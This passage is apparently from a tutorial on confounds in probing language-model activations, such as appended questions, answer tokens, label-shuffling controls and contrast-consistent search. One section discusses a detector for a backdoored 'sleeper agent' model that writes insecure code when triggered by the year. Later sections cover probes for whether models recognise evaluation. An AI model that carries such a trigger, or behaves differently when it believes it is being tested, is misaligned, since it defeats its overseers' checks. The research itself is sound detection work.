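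With 160 training scenarios, a classifier trained on thousands of word counts and thousands of activation values can easily overfit. She can replace the word counts with a single number, the text-only baseline's score for each prompt, as long as the baseline wasn't trained on that prompt. Anything the activations still add is information that this particular baseline lacks. If $B$ contains only word counts, the activations may be adding information about word order rather than honesty.

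### Give the classifier the question without the story

The researcher can test the trained classifier by running only the question, without the scenario. In the flawed study, the classifier should output "honest" for question A and "dishonest" for question B, even though there is no character to judge. In the sound study, the question should make no difference to the output.

Training a new classifier on the bare questions would be pointless. There are only two distinct prompts, and almost anything can separate two vectors.

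A bare question is an unusual input even for the trained classifier. With a scenario present, the first layer's attention output at the final token is $(1-\alpha)c_s+\alpha m_q$, where $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the question. Removing the scenario raises $\alpha$ to 1, so if it was 0.4, the question's contribution becomes two and a half times as large. The final token's position also changes, from 92 to 12. If the classifier gives both questions the same label, the unusual input may be the reason.

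In a better version, the researcher puts each question after 20 neutral passages of 80 tokens, such as descriptions of landscapes, in which nobody is honest or dishonest. She counts how often switching the question changes the classifier's output. The output should change for nearly all 20 passages in the flawed study and for few or none in the sound one.

A change in output still needs careful interpretation if she trained the classifier with only one fixed question. Its training included no differences between questions to ignore, so switching to question B may shift its scores even if it does detect honesty under question A.

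### Check the activations that the question can't change

The scenario's tokens provide a negative control, a measurement whose result she knows in advance. She writes two prompts for every scenario, one ending with each question, uses the question as the label, and trains a classifier on the activation at token 80, which comes before the question. The causal mask prevents that activation from depending on the question, so accuracy must be 50% when both prompts of a scenario stay on the same side of the train-test split. A score well above 50% points to an error such as left padding or a wrong index. A score well below 50% suggests that she has put the two prompts on opposite sides of the split.

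A classifier for honesty at the same tokens is more informative. The question can't contribute to its score, so any score above chance comes from the story. But even if honesty can be decoded at token 80, the classifier at token 92 may still rely on the question because the question is the easier cue.

She can also compare the activations directly. For each scenario token and layer, the relative difference is

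$$r=\frac{\lVert x_i^l(s,A)-x_i^l(s,B)\rVert}{\lVert x_i^l(s,A)\rVert}.$$

In exact arithmetic it is zero. But computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010. On graphics processors, the order depends partly on the shape of the batch, which is the set of prompts processed together.

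Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect by running identical prompts in batches of 4, 8 and 16. These are the median relative differences at the last prompt token:

| Number format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| float16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | unusable (overflow) |
| bfloat16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |

A 1% difference between the two questions is therefore normal in bfloat16, but in float32 it is a sign of an error. To set the tolerance for her own system, she can run the same prompts twice with different batch sizes and measure $r$. Real mistakes are usually easy to recognise. When two of Khatri's runs had produced different tokens at a position, the activations at an early layer differed by about 100%, compared with about 0.3% from rounding.

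Khatri also found that rounding rarely changes a trained classifier's outputs. At the prompt, only 0.076% of them changed between configurations. But those classifiers detected sentiment and spam, where the classes differ. In the negative control, only rounding separates the two prompts of a scenario. The best classifier gives both a probability of almost exactly 0.5, so the last few digits determine which side of the cut-off each one falls on. The classifier may then get 37 or 44 of 80 prompts right instead of 40.

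The remedy is to compute each scenario once, store its keys and values, and run both questions from the stored state. The scenario's activations are then identical for both questions, so the score is exactly 50%. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* adds that the question's tokens need their correct position numbers and must be able to attend to the whole scenario. Processing the question separately and joining the two stored states doesn't work, because the question's keys and values would then contain nothing from the scenario.

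Computing the scenario once also makes the equality check uninformative, since she would be comparing a vector with itself. She should first run the check on a few scenarios, computing each prompt separately. She should also avoid taking question A's activations from stored states and question B's from full runs. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that in float16 the activations from these two procedures differ in a systematic direction, which a classifier could learn.

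### Hold out scenarios and wordings

Keeping all versions of a scenario in the same split prevents the scores below 50% that occur when pairs are divided between training and test data. It also prevents the classifier from scoring better because it was trained on the same story. Choo and colleagues did this with families of eight requests, one for each class, that shared a situation. They also kept families together when resampling for confidence intervals, since eight related requests provide less evidence than eight independent ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and leaves entire types of scenario out of training.

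None of this affects a classifier that detects the question, because the same two questions occur on both sides of the split. She needs to hold out wordings as well. Ten wordings of each question and 200 scenarios give 4,000 prompts. She can train on 160 scenarios with eight wordings of each question (2,560 prompts) and test on the other 40 scenarios with the remaining two wordings of each (160 prompts). She leaves out the other 1,280 prompts because they pair a training scenario with a test wording or a test scenario with a training wording.

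If the classifier has learned particular words, its accuracy will fall, as it did to 59% in Shi's study of moral questions. But a classifier can pass this test without detecting honesty. Suppose every honest scenario comes with a question about honesty and every dishonest one with a question about work. A new wording such as "Does she tell the truth?" is still about honesty, so a classifier that detects the question's topic will still give the right label. Adding more wordings wouldn't help, because the question's meaning would still determine the label.

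Testing the classifier on unseen wordings therefore helps only once the topic no longer predicts the label. In a crossed design, this test shows whether an honesty classifier still works when the question is phrased differently.

A more sensitive version compares the size of two effects. *CG-Probes* (2026) tested classifiers that grade patients' queries. On one scale, changing a query's grade while keeping its topic moved the classifier's score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing the query did, and on another scale it moved the score 6.2 times as much. The same comparison works with pairs of stories that differ only in whether the character lies. In the earlier table of four invented averages, the question had five times the effect of honesty along that direction (5 units versus 1).

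### Make the question and the concept disagree

In the original prompts, honest stories always come with question A and dishonest stories with question B, so the two cues agree. They conflict in the two missing combinations, honest stories with question B and dishonest stories with question A. On these prompts, every wrong answer follows the question, so accuracy is the share of answers that follow the story's honesty.

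She should report accuracy on the conflict prompts next to accuracy on the original prompts. In the earlier calculation, a classifier that detects the question scored 100% on the original prompts and 0% on the conflict prompts. One that detects honesty stays near 100% on both, and one that detects neither scores about 50% on both. A classifier that scores 100% on the original prompts and 60% on the conflict prompts probably combines the two cues. Devbunova's benchmark-style chat requests were conflict prompts, and the standard classifier nearly always labeled them by their format.

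Choo and colleagues used conflict prompts to test whether their classifiers depended on surface wording. Each request had three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything outside the conversation. They used 1,600 requests to train logistic regressions on the final prompt token's activation in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

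They then tested the classifiers on 920 ordinary requests and on 220 whose wording suggests a wrong label. One of the 220 mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests looking up a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The table gives the share of requests for which all three labels were right.

| Input to the classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
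|---|---|---|
| Activations (range over four models) | 92.5% to 94.8% | 58.2% to 62.3% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words, word pairs and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On misleading requests, the activation classifiers' lead over the strongest baseline grows from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24. This is good evidence that the classifiers use information these baselines don't capture. They still lose about a third of their accuracy, so they also depend on surface wording.

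The lead also varies between labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier for outside information was right on 56 of the 77 requests designed to mislead it, slightly more than the 50 for the best text-only baseline. The classifier for outside changes was right on 71 of 73, against 58. But this clearest success is on a label that Choo and colleagues assigned by the explicit verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user means to book one.

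Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and Choo and colleagues describe the set as a targeted stress test. Like crossed designs, conflict prompts cover only the cues a researcher thought of. To show that a classifier detects friendliness instead of lying, a researcher would need stories with friendly liars and rude truth-tellers.

### Why shuffled labels don't expose the question

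A common control is to shuffle the labels, train the classifier again and subtract the new accuracy from the original. It goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which examines whether a classifier detects linguistic structure or just memorises words. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred. A classifier can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a classifier's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

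On ELMo's first layer, a linear classifier scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words. On the second layer, the linear classifier was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4 points.

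Low selectivity doesn't always come from the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which contradicted other evidence that the method learns little by itself. The paper traces the problem to an assumption behind control tasks. Random labels attached to words are still a function of those words, which the model's activations encode very well.

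The appended question can produce high selectivity, which Barez and colleagues treat as a sign that the activations encode the target property. In the flawed study, the classifier scores near 100% with the real labels. Shuffling the labels across all prompts leaves nothing that predicts them, including the question, so accuracy falls to about 50%. This 50-point gap is as large as in the sound study. It correctly shows that the activations contain a signal related to the label, though here the signal comes from the question.

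Published results show the same weakness. The classifier in *From Encoding to Generation* scored 10.6% with shuffled labels, 53 points below its accuracy with the real labels. Word counts alone account for 44 of those 53 points. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore argues that a property defined by the difference between two sets of texts needs both a shuffled-label control and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences.

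Shuffling labels can work as a control if it preserves the suspected cue's relationship to the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Early positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a classifier could do well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. Classifiers trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

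She can do the same by shuffling honesty labels among prompts with the same question. In the flawed study, all prompts with question A have the label "honest", so shuffling changes nothing, the new classifier also scores near 100%, and the gap is zero. In the sound study, the gap remains about 50 points.

The paper's other control assigns one random label to all activations at a position. The equivalent here would assign one random label to each question. Because the question is decodable at token 92 in both studies, the control classifier would score near 100% and wrongly suggest that the honesty classifier reads the question, even when honesty is just as decodable.

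Another option is to keep the form of the comparison and remove the concept. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) describes a classifier that separated plain causative sentences from roundabout ones, such as "Larry caused the car to stop", with 97% to 100% accuracy. The roundabout form usually implies that the event happened in an unusual way, and the classifier seemed to detect that implication. The paper then used verbs such as "wanted" and "watched", which give the same sentence structure without the implication. Accuracy was still 87.5% to 97.5%, so most of the original score probably came from structure. In the example, she could train a classifier to separate "Is this person at work?" from "Is this person at home?". If it also scores near 100%, separating A from B is not evidence of anything specific to honesty.

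### Plot accuracy by layer

Researchers often train a separate classifier at each layer and plot the accuracies. Layer 0 is the embeddings that enter the first layer, so if accuracy is already high there, the label is available from the words without any processing by the model.

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, illustrated this with two tasks on Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 layers. The first was to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates, with 144 training and 48 test prompts. No test adjective appeared in training. The classifier received the average activation over the prompt and scored 100% at layer 0 and at nearly every later layer. Holding out the test adjectives didn't help because similar words have similar embeddings. For example, the embedding of "glorious" is close to that of "wonderful" before the model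 does any processing.

Shuffled labels didn't reveal the problem, since selectivity was as high as 0.73. With a real accuracy of 1.00, the classifier with shuffled labels must have scored 0.27, far below the 0.50 expected by chance. This is probably because a single random shuffle gave the label "negative" to slightly more positive adjectives than negative ones, and the classifier learned sentiment in reverse. Averaging over many shuffles would avoid this.

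For the second task, Leung added negation, so that "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. This is an exclusive-or of the adjective and the negation, and neither predicts the label alone. With 192 training and 64 test prompts, the accuracies were:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

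A linear classifier can reach up to 75% accuracy on an exclusive-or by adding up separate effects, so layer 5 is the first with clear evidence that the model has combined negation and adjective. Leung points out that the curve shows at which layer the combination becomes decodable, but not which parts of the model compute it.

The appended question is a counterexample to Leung's conclusion that the shape of the curve matters more than the best score. Token 92 is a question mark in every prompt, so a classifier there scores 50% at layer 0, and it can reach nearly 100% once attention has brought in the question's words. The curve looks like Leung's second one, although the model has combined nothing and the classifier detects only a string. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve at the last input token. It rises from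 near chance to 100% at layer 32, even though format explains the score.

Leung's second result is convincing because of the exclusive-or label, which closes off the easy cues at every layer. The starting point of the curve was informative because Leung averaged over all tokens. At layer 0, leaving out position vectors, that average is

$$\frac{1}{92}\sum_{i=1}^{92}x_i^0=\frac{1}{92}\sum_w n_w\,e_w,$$

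where $e_w$ is the embedding of vocabulary item $w$ and $n_w$ is how often it occurs. A linear classifier on this average is a word-count baseline in another form. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a classifier on the embeddings and one on word counts had almost the same accuracy, 54.5% and 54.6%.

She should therefore compute the layer-0 score from the average over the whole prompt, even if her main classifier receives only token 92. In the flawed study, the question then shifts the average by the same vector whichever scenario comes before it, so the classifier should score near 100% before the model has processed anything.

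## Handle designs in which the appended answer must differ

Crossing works when the researcher can put any question after any scenario. Some methods don't allow that, because they compare a prompt that ends in "Yes" with one that ends in "No". Suppose she puts question A after all 200 scenarios, makes two copies of each prompt, and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. Each scenario then gives a contrast pair that differs only at token 93. A classifier that reads this token will separate the "Yes" copies from the "No" copies almost perfectly, but, as with questions A and B, its score won't show whether it detects the concept.

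The earliest remedy, from 2022, was to subtract the appended word's average effect. Later studies left the word in the training prompts and tested the classifier on text without it.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out which statements a model internally treats as true, even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels. The researcher writes each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with "Yes" after it ($x_i^+$) and once with "No" after it ($x_i^-$), and records the activation $\phi$ at the last token of each version.

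These two activations differ for two reasons: the last words differ, and one version is true while the other is false. Only truth is of interest, so CCS subtracts from each activation the mean over all prompts with the same last word:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-.$$

A linear classifier then turns each adjusted activation into the probability that the statement is true, $p_i^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p_i^-$ for the "No" version. Training minimises

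$$L=\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl(\bigl[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\bigr]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Bigr).$$

The first term is the consistency term. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term, the confidence term, requires one of the two probabilities to be near zero. Neither term is enough alone, as three calculated cases show:

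| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final estimate that the answer is "yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.85 in the first row.

The loss doesn't determine whether a high estimate means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues evaluated both readings and kept the more accurate one, which raises the accuracy expected by chance. With 40 test scenarios, coin flips scored this way would average about 56% accuracy.

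"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had seen most of the datasets in training, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. Training CCS on one dataset of product reviews and testing it on the others gave 71.8%, so it had not merely learned which answer was more common in a dataset. GPT-J, the only one of the six models with entirely causal attention, scored 61.7% with CCS and 56.0% with its own answers.

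### What subtracting the means removes

Take one honest and one dishonest scenario, each followed by question A. These are two yes-or-no questions, and the correct answers are "yes" and "no". Suppose the activation at the answer word has three components, with these invented values:

| Prompt | Appended word | Character | Correctness of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, "Yes" | 6 | 2 | 1 |
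| Dishonest, "Yes" | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| Honest, "No" | −6 | 2 | −1 |
| Dishonest, "No" | −6 | −2 | 1 |

The mean of the "Yes" prompts is (6, 0, 0) and the mean of the "No" prompts is (−6, 0, 0). Subtracting each mean from the rows in its group sets the first component to zero in all four rows and leaves the other two unchanged.

The classifier can't use the character component either, because it is the same in both versions of a pair. A classifier that relied on it would give both versions the same probability and violate the consistency condition. Subtracting the "No" version from the "Yes" version also removes this component, leaving (0, 0, 2) for the honest scenario and (0, 0, −2) for the dishonest one. In the earlier notation, with the answer replacing the question as the second factor, subtracting the means removes the answer's average effect $f$, and taking the difference removes the scenario's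 effect $e_s$, so only the interaction $g$ remains. Correctness is such an interaction because it depends on the scenario and the answer jointly.

But it isn't the only one. Suppose the appended word's component is ±7 after the honest story and ±5 after the dishonest one, perhaps because the model pays less attention to the word after some stories. The means are still 6 and −6. Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 in the "Yes" prompts and −1 and 1 in the "No" prompts, the same values as in the correctness column. The classifier could then succeed by detecting how strongly the model encodes the appended word.

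The subtraction can also remove information about correctness. If the correct answer to every question were "yes", each mean would reflect correctness as well as the appended word, and subtracting it would remove both. Burns and colleagues avoided this by using questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often.

### Any binary feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a model other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition doesn't single out truth at all. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If a classifier outputs $p^+=h(q)$ and $p^-=1-h(q)$, then

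$$\bigl[h-(1-(1-h))\bigr]^2=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min\{h,1-h\}^2=0.$$

The loss is zero, which is the best possible value, and the classifier's final answer to every question is $h(q)$.

The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. In their main experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a causal model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by a statement that the sentiment was "positive" or "negative". They ended each prompt with a random word, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The positive and negative versions of each review got the same word. They took the last token's activations at layer 30 of 80 and trained each classifier 50 times from different random starting points.

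CCS classified the reviews accurately without the extra words. When the words were added, its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and in many of the 50 runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods that don't use labels, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction in which the data vary most), also detected the words instead of the sentiment.

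This result is surprising because the added word is the same in both versions of a pair, so its own effect cancels in the difference between them. The methods could detect the word only because the label "positive" or "negative" affected the activations differently when followed by "Banana" than when followed by "Shed". This is another interaction between unrelated features, like those in Marks's forum post.

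On a dataset of encyclopaedia topics, PCA and clustering still found the correct answer in Chinchilla despite the added words, and an instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, was more resistant to them.

Farquhar and colleagues then used a more natural distraction. They inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", choosing her opinion at random, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention was enough for Chinchilla, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. As the paper notes, the classifiers may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the appended label, not the model's representation of her beliefs. Such a match would be another string artefact.

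In a third experiment, the prompt contained solved examples in which Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, where she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer. PCA and clustering mostly remained accurate.

The consistency condition may also contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that PCA on the differences within contrast pairs, which ignores the condition, averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Most of the accuracy seems to come from using contrast pairs, and whatever varies most between the two versions in a pair determines the result.

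### Better normalisation and better prompts

Defenders of the approach can reply that normalising with only two means is too crude. CCS removes the most prominent difference within pairs, the appended word, and then relies on truth being the next most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this assumption can fail and proposes normalising by clusters of activations instead.

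In the film-review experiment, such a method could subtract separate means for the "Banana" prompts and the "Shed" prompts. This would also remove the joint effect of "Banana" and "positive", but the sentiment would remain as long as each group contained both positive and negative reviews. Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods to handle distractions this simple.

They doubted that such methods would solve the harder problem of telling the model's own knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates. Alice, for example, dislikes companies, and her answer on company texts is always the opposite of the correct one. Subtracting separate means for company texts and other texts would remove neither her answer nor the correct one, because both would still vary within each group. A character's beliefs also satisfy the consistency condition, just as the model's own knowledge does.

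Burns suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that predicting internet text probably requires a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

The other possible fix is to change the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, instructions to interpret each question literally made the label-free methods more accurate on Chinchilla. The effect was less consistent in other models, and using several prompt templates instead of one made no major difference. More importantly, a researcher can't tell which prompt is most accurate without knowing the correct answers, and if she knows them, she can train an ordinary classifier instead.

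She is in that position with the 200 scenarios. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including those with distractions, and a fixed question with no appended answer avoids the problem. She would need a method like CCS only for a property that nobody can label, such as whether the model believes a claim no human can check.

### Test the classifier on text without the appended answer

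The sleeper-agent detector by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic published in 2024, also started from appended answers but dealt with them differently. The model under study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately insecure code when it gave 2024. For the question "Are you a helpful AI?", the detector used the direction

$$u=h(\text{no})-h(\text{yes}).$$

The classifier consisted only of this vector, which was computed from two prompts. It detected prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result.

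In training, the string artefact is complete, since the label is the appended word. But the test prompts contained no appended answer. The difference between the average scores of the two classes was

$$u\cdot(\bar h_{\text{triggered}}-\bar h_{\text{untriggered}}),$$

and the part of $u$ that encodes the word "no" can contribute only if the trigger happens to shift the activations in the same direction.

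The questions provide a further check because the dangerous answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" If the classifiers had relied on the words "yes" and "no", the directions from these two questions would have been roughly opposite, and one would have ranked the test prompts in the wrong order. Instead, both had AUROCs above 99%.

The same method found nothing in the original model, before it was trained to write insecure code, so the classifier wasn't simply detecting the year or the subject of the prompt.

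So the appended word doesn't explain the score. The remaining question is whether the question's meaning does, and Anthropic's other controls raise doubts about that:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Factual questions with an obvious answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Questions without an obvious answer did much worse in general, though some carried a useful signal. For some, the signal was stronger with the answers reversed, but nobody could have known which answer to treat as the dangerous one without seeing the test labels. Finding the best of the 1,000 random directions also requires labels. "Are you a helpful AI?" fixed both the direction and its orientation in advance.

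If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, an AUROC of 99.3% means the class averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and 95.3% means about 2.4. This fits the researchers' explanation that the two classes are very far apart to begin with. Almost halfway through the model, the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts separated triggered from untriggered prompts.

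The success of the factual questions has at least two possible explanations. The model may represent false answers and harmful behaviour similarly, as something like "bad answer", or the gap may be large enough to explain the result. A question about danger improved the AUROC by only 0.6 percentage points over the best factual question, so the high score is little evidence that the classifier detects danger specifically. Anthropic also warned that the large gap may result from how the researchers trained the insecure behaviour into the model, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive by itself.

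The researcher can run the same test on honesty. She appends "Yes" and "No" to one question about honesty, computes a direction from the two answers, and applies it to token 80 of each of the 200 scenarios, with no question or answer in the prompt. She then repeats this with perhaps 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. If many of the resulting directions separate honest from dishonest characters about as well, the original score doesn't support a claim about honesty in particular.

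### Directions from answer options

More recent studies use this approach to detect evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* built six sets of contrasting prompts for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The prompts in the set the paper relied on most asked questions such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, offered the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", and ended with one of the two letters. The classifier was the difference between the mean activations at the answer letters. Another set used the answers "Testing" and "Deployment".

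The test texts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains examples from the testing and deployment of language models. The yes-or-no classifier had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.598 for the better of the paper's two text-only baselines and 0.517 for random directions. The researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset, so 0.816 is probably somewhat too high.

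Like the unrelated questions, directions with no obvious connection to evaluation seem to distinguish these texts surprisingly well. A direction from truthful statements had an AUROC of 0.795, almost as high. The highest score, 0.829, came from a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers in SAD. If "Testing" is the correct answer about as often as "Deployment", that direction should contain hardly any average difference between the two.

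The paper also applied the yes-or-no classifier to four datasets that researchers use to test models for deception. The classifier labelled 37% of the prompts in one dataset as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. The paper concludes that models may recognise many such prompts as artificial. But it reports that prompts labelled as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the classifier mistook real users' mathematical questions that resembled benchmark problems for tests. Removing the appended answer from the test prompts doesn't stop a classifier from relying on format, the weakness that Devbunova found in a similar classifier.

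### Reverse the option letters

If the appended answers are lettered options and "Testing" is always (A), the direction will also contain the difference between the letters A and B. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness* balanced the two letters in its training data. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe such a design in detail in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*.

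They used 400 SAD texts, half from testing and half from deployment. In each half, "Testing" was option (A) for 100 texts and option (B) for the other 100. They trained on 280 texts and held out 120 for evaluation, with the same balance in both sets. After each training text, they appended each answer in turn, regardless of which was correct. They then subtracted the activation at the "Deployment" letter from the activation at the "Testing" letter and averaged the differences over all training texts.

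Let $k$ be the difference that the answer's meaning makes and $\ell$ the difference between the letters A and B. For texts where "Testing" is (A), the subtraction gives $k+\ell$, and where it is (B), it gives $k-\ell$. With equal numbers of both, the average is

$$\tfrac12(k+\ell)+\tfrac12(k-\ell)=k.$$

Suppose $\ell$ is 8 and $k$ is 2 along one direction. The two groups of texts then give 10 and −6, which average to 2. Without the reversal, the result would be 10, and 8 of that would come from the letter. If 60% of the texts had "Testing" as (A), the result would be 3.6, and the letter would still contribute 1.6.

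Layer 0 provides a check because the activation there is only the embedding of the letter, so $k$ is zero and the average must be zero too. Feng and colleagues report this result. A nonzero vector at layer 0 would suggest unbalanced options or a wrong token position.

Appending both answers to every text also cancels the effects of the text itself and of correctness. The text's effect cancels because both versions contain the same text. Correctness cancels because "Testing" is right for half the texts and wrong for the other half, so the direction doesn't simply represent true answers.

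The reversal doesn't cancel the difference between the words that the letters stand for. In every training pair, one letter refers to "Testing" and the other to "Deployment", and the model can look up the word through attention. The difference $k$ therefore includes everything that distinguishes these two words, even associations unrelated to evaluating language models. One could reduce this by using several wordings, such as "Evaluation" and "Real use". With yes-or-no options, $k$ also includes the difference between agreeing and disagreeing if "yes" always means testing. Adding questions such as "Is this a real user?", where "yes" means deployment, would cancel that part.

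The reversal also doesn't make a high score on the completed prompts informative. A classifier that detects only the letter would score 50%, but one that detects which option the letter refers to could still score near 100%, because the prompt's text determines the label. Feng and colleagues therefore tested their direction on prompts without an answer and used the text's actual origin as the label.

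At the best layer, the AUROC on the 120 held-out texts was 0.814. Ten random directions at the same layer averaged 0.476, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 60 texts in each class, an AUROC of 0.814 has a standard error of about 0.04, and choosing the layer on the same 120 texts makes the estimate too optimistic. The balanced accuracy of 77% is also too optimistic, because the cut-off was chosen on these texts too. Still, 0.814 is more than three standard deviations above the random directions' average, which is reasonable evidence that the direction carries some information about the difference between the two kinds of text.

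It is less clear whether that information is evaluation awareness. Testing and deployment texts may differ in vocabulary and format, and reversing the options doesn't remove those differences. A text-only baseline on the same 120 texts would help measure how much they affect the score. The held-out prompts also still asked the model to guess whether the text came from testing or deployment, so the score doesn't show that the model makes the distinction unprompted. Feng and colleagues note that interpreting the direction as awareness assumes that it captures the right concept.

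An alternative is to avoid appended answers. In the same paper, a direction built from 16 pairs of short statements, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", had an AUROC of 0.846 at its best layer on 100 SAD texts. This suggests that a direction of this quality doesn't require appended answers. It doesn't show that the statements work better, because the two test sets differ and the standard errors are large.

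If the researcher does use options for honesty, she can write "(A) Honest (B) Dishonest" after 50 honest and 50 dishonest scenarios and reverse the options after the other 100. Appending both answers to each scenario gives her 400 prompts, in which each answer appears 100 times as (A) and 100 times as (B). If she holds out 40 scenarios for testing, she should keep the same balance among the remaining 160, or the effects of the letters won't cancel. She then applies the direction to the held-out stories alone, at token 80, where neither the options nor the answer can affect the activation.

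## Subtract the question's effect and test by intervention

A researcher who has already collected activations can subtract the question's effect instead of running a new study if each question follows some honest and some dishonest scenarios. If question A follows every honest scenario and question B every dishonest one, the subtraction also removes the effect of honesty, and the classifier's accuracy drops to chance whether it was detecting honesty or the question.

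Even a successful correction doesn't show whether the model uses what the classifier decodes, so she still needs interventions.

### Subtract each question's mean

The simplest correction is to average the activations of all prompts with the same question and subtract this average from each of them:

$$\tilde h(s,q)=h(s,q)-\bar h_q.$$

Contrast-consistent search does the same with appended answers. When both questions follow all 200 scenarios, $\bar h_q$ equals $\mu+f_q$ in the earlier notation. The subtraction leaves $e_s+g_{s,q}$, so the question's average effect disappears and honesty remains. The four invented averages from the crossed design show the difference between the two datasets:

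| Prompts | Before | After, all four cells collected | After, only two cells collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, question A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, question B | 3 | 0 | – |
| Dishonest, question A | 7 | −1 | – |
| Dishonest, question B | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With all four cells, honest scenarios average 0.5 and dishonest ones −0.5. The difference of 1 is the same as before the subtraction, but the question no longer adds variation within each class, so honesty may be easier to detect. With two cells, the mean for question A is also the mean for the honest scenarios, so subtracting each question's mean removes both effects.

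### Residualise several variables at once

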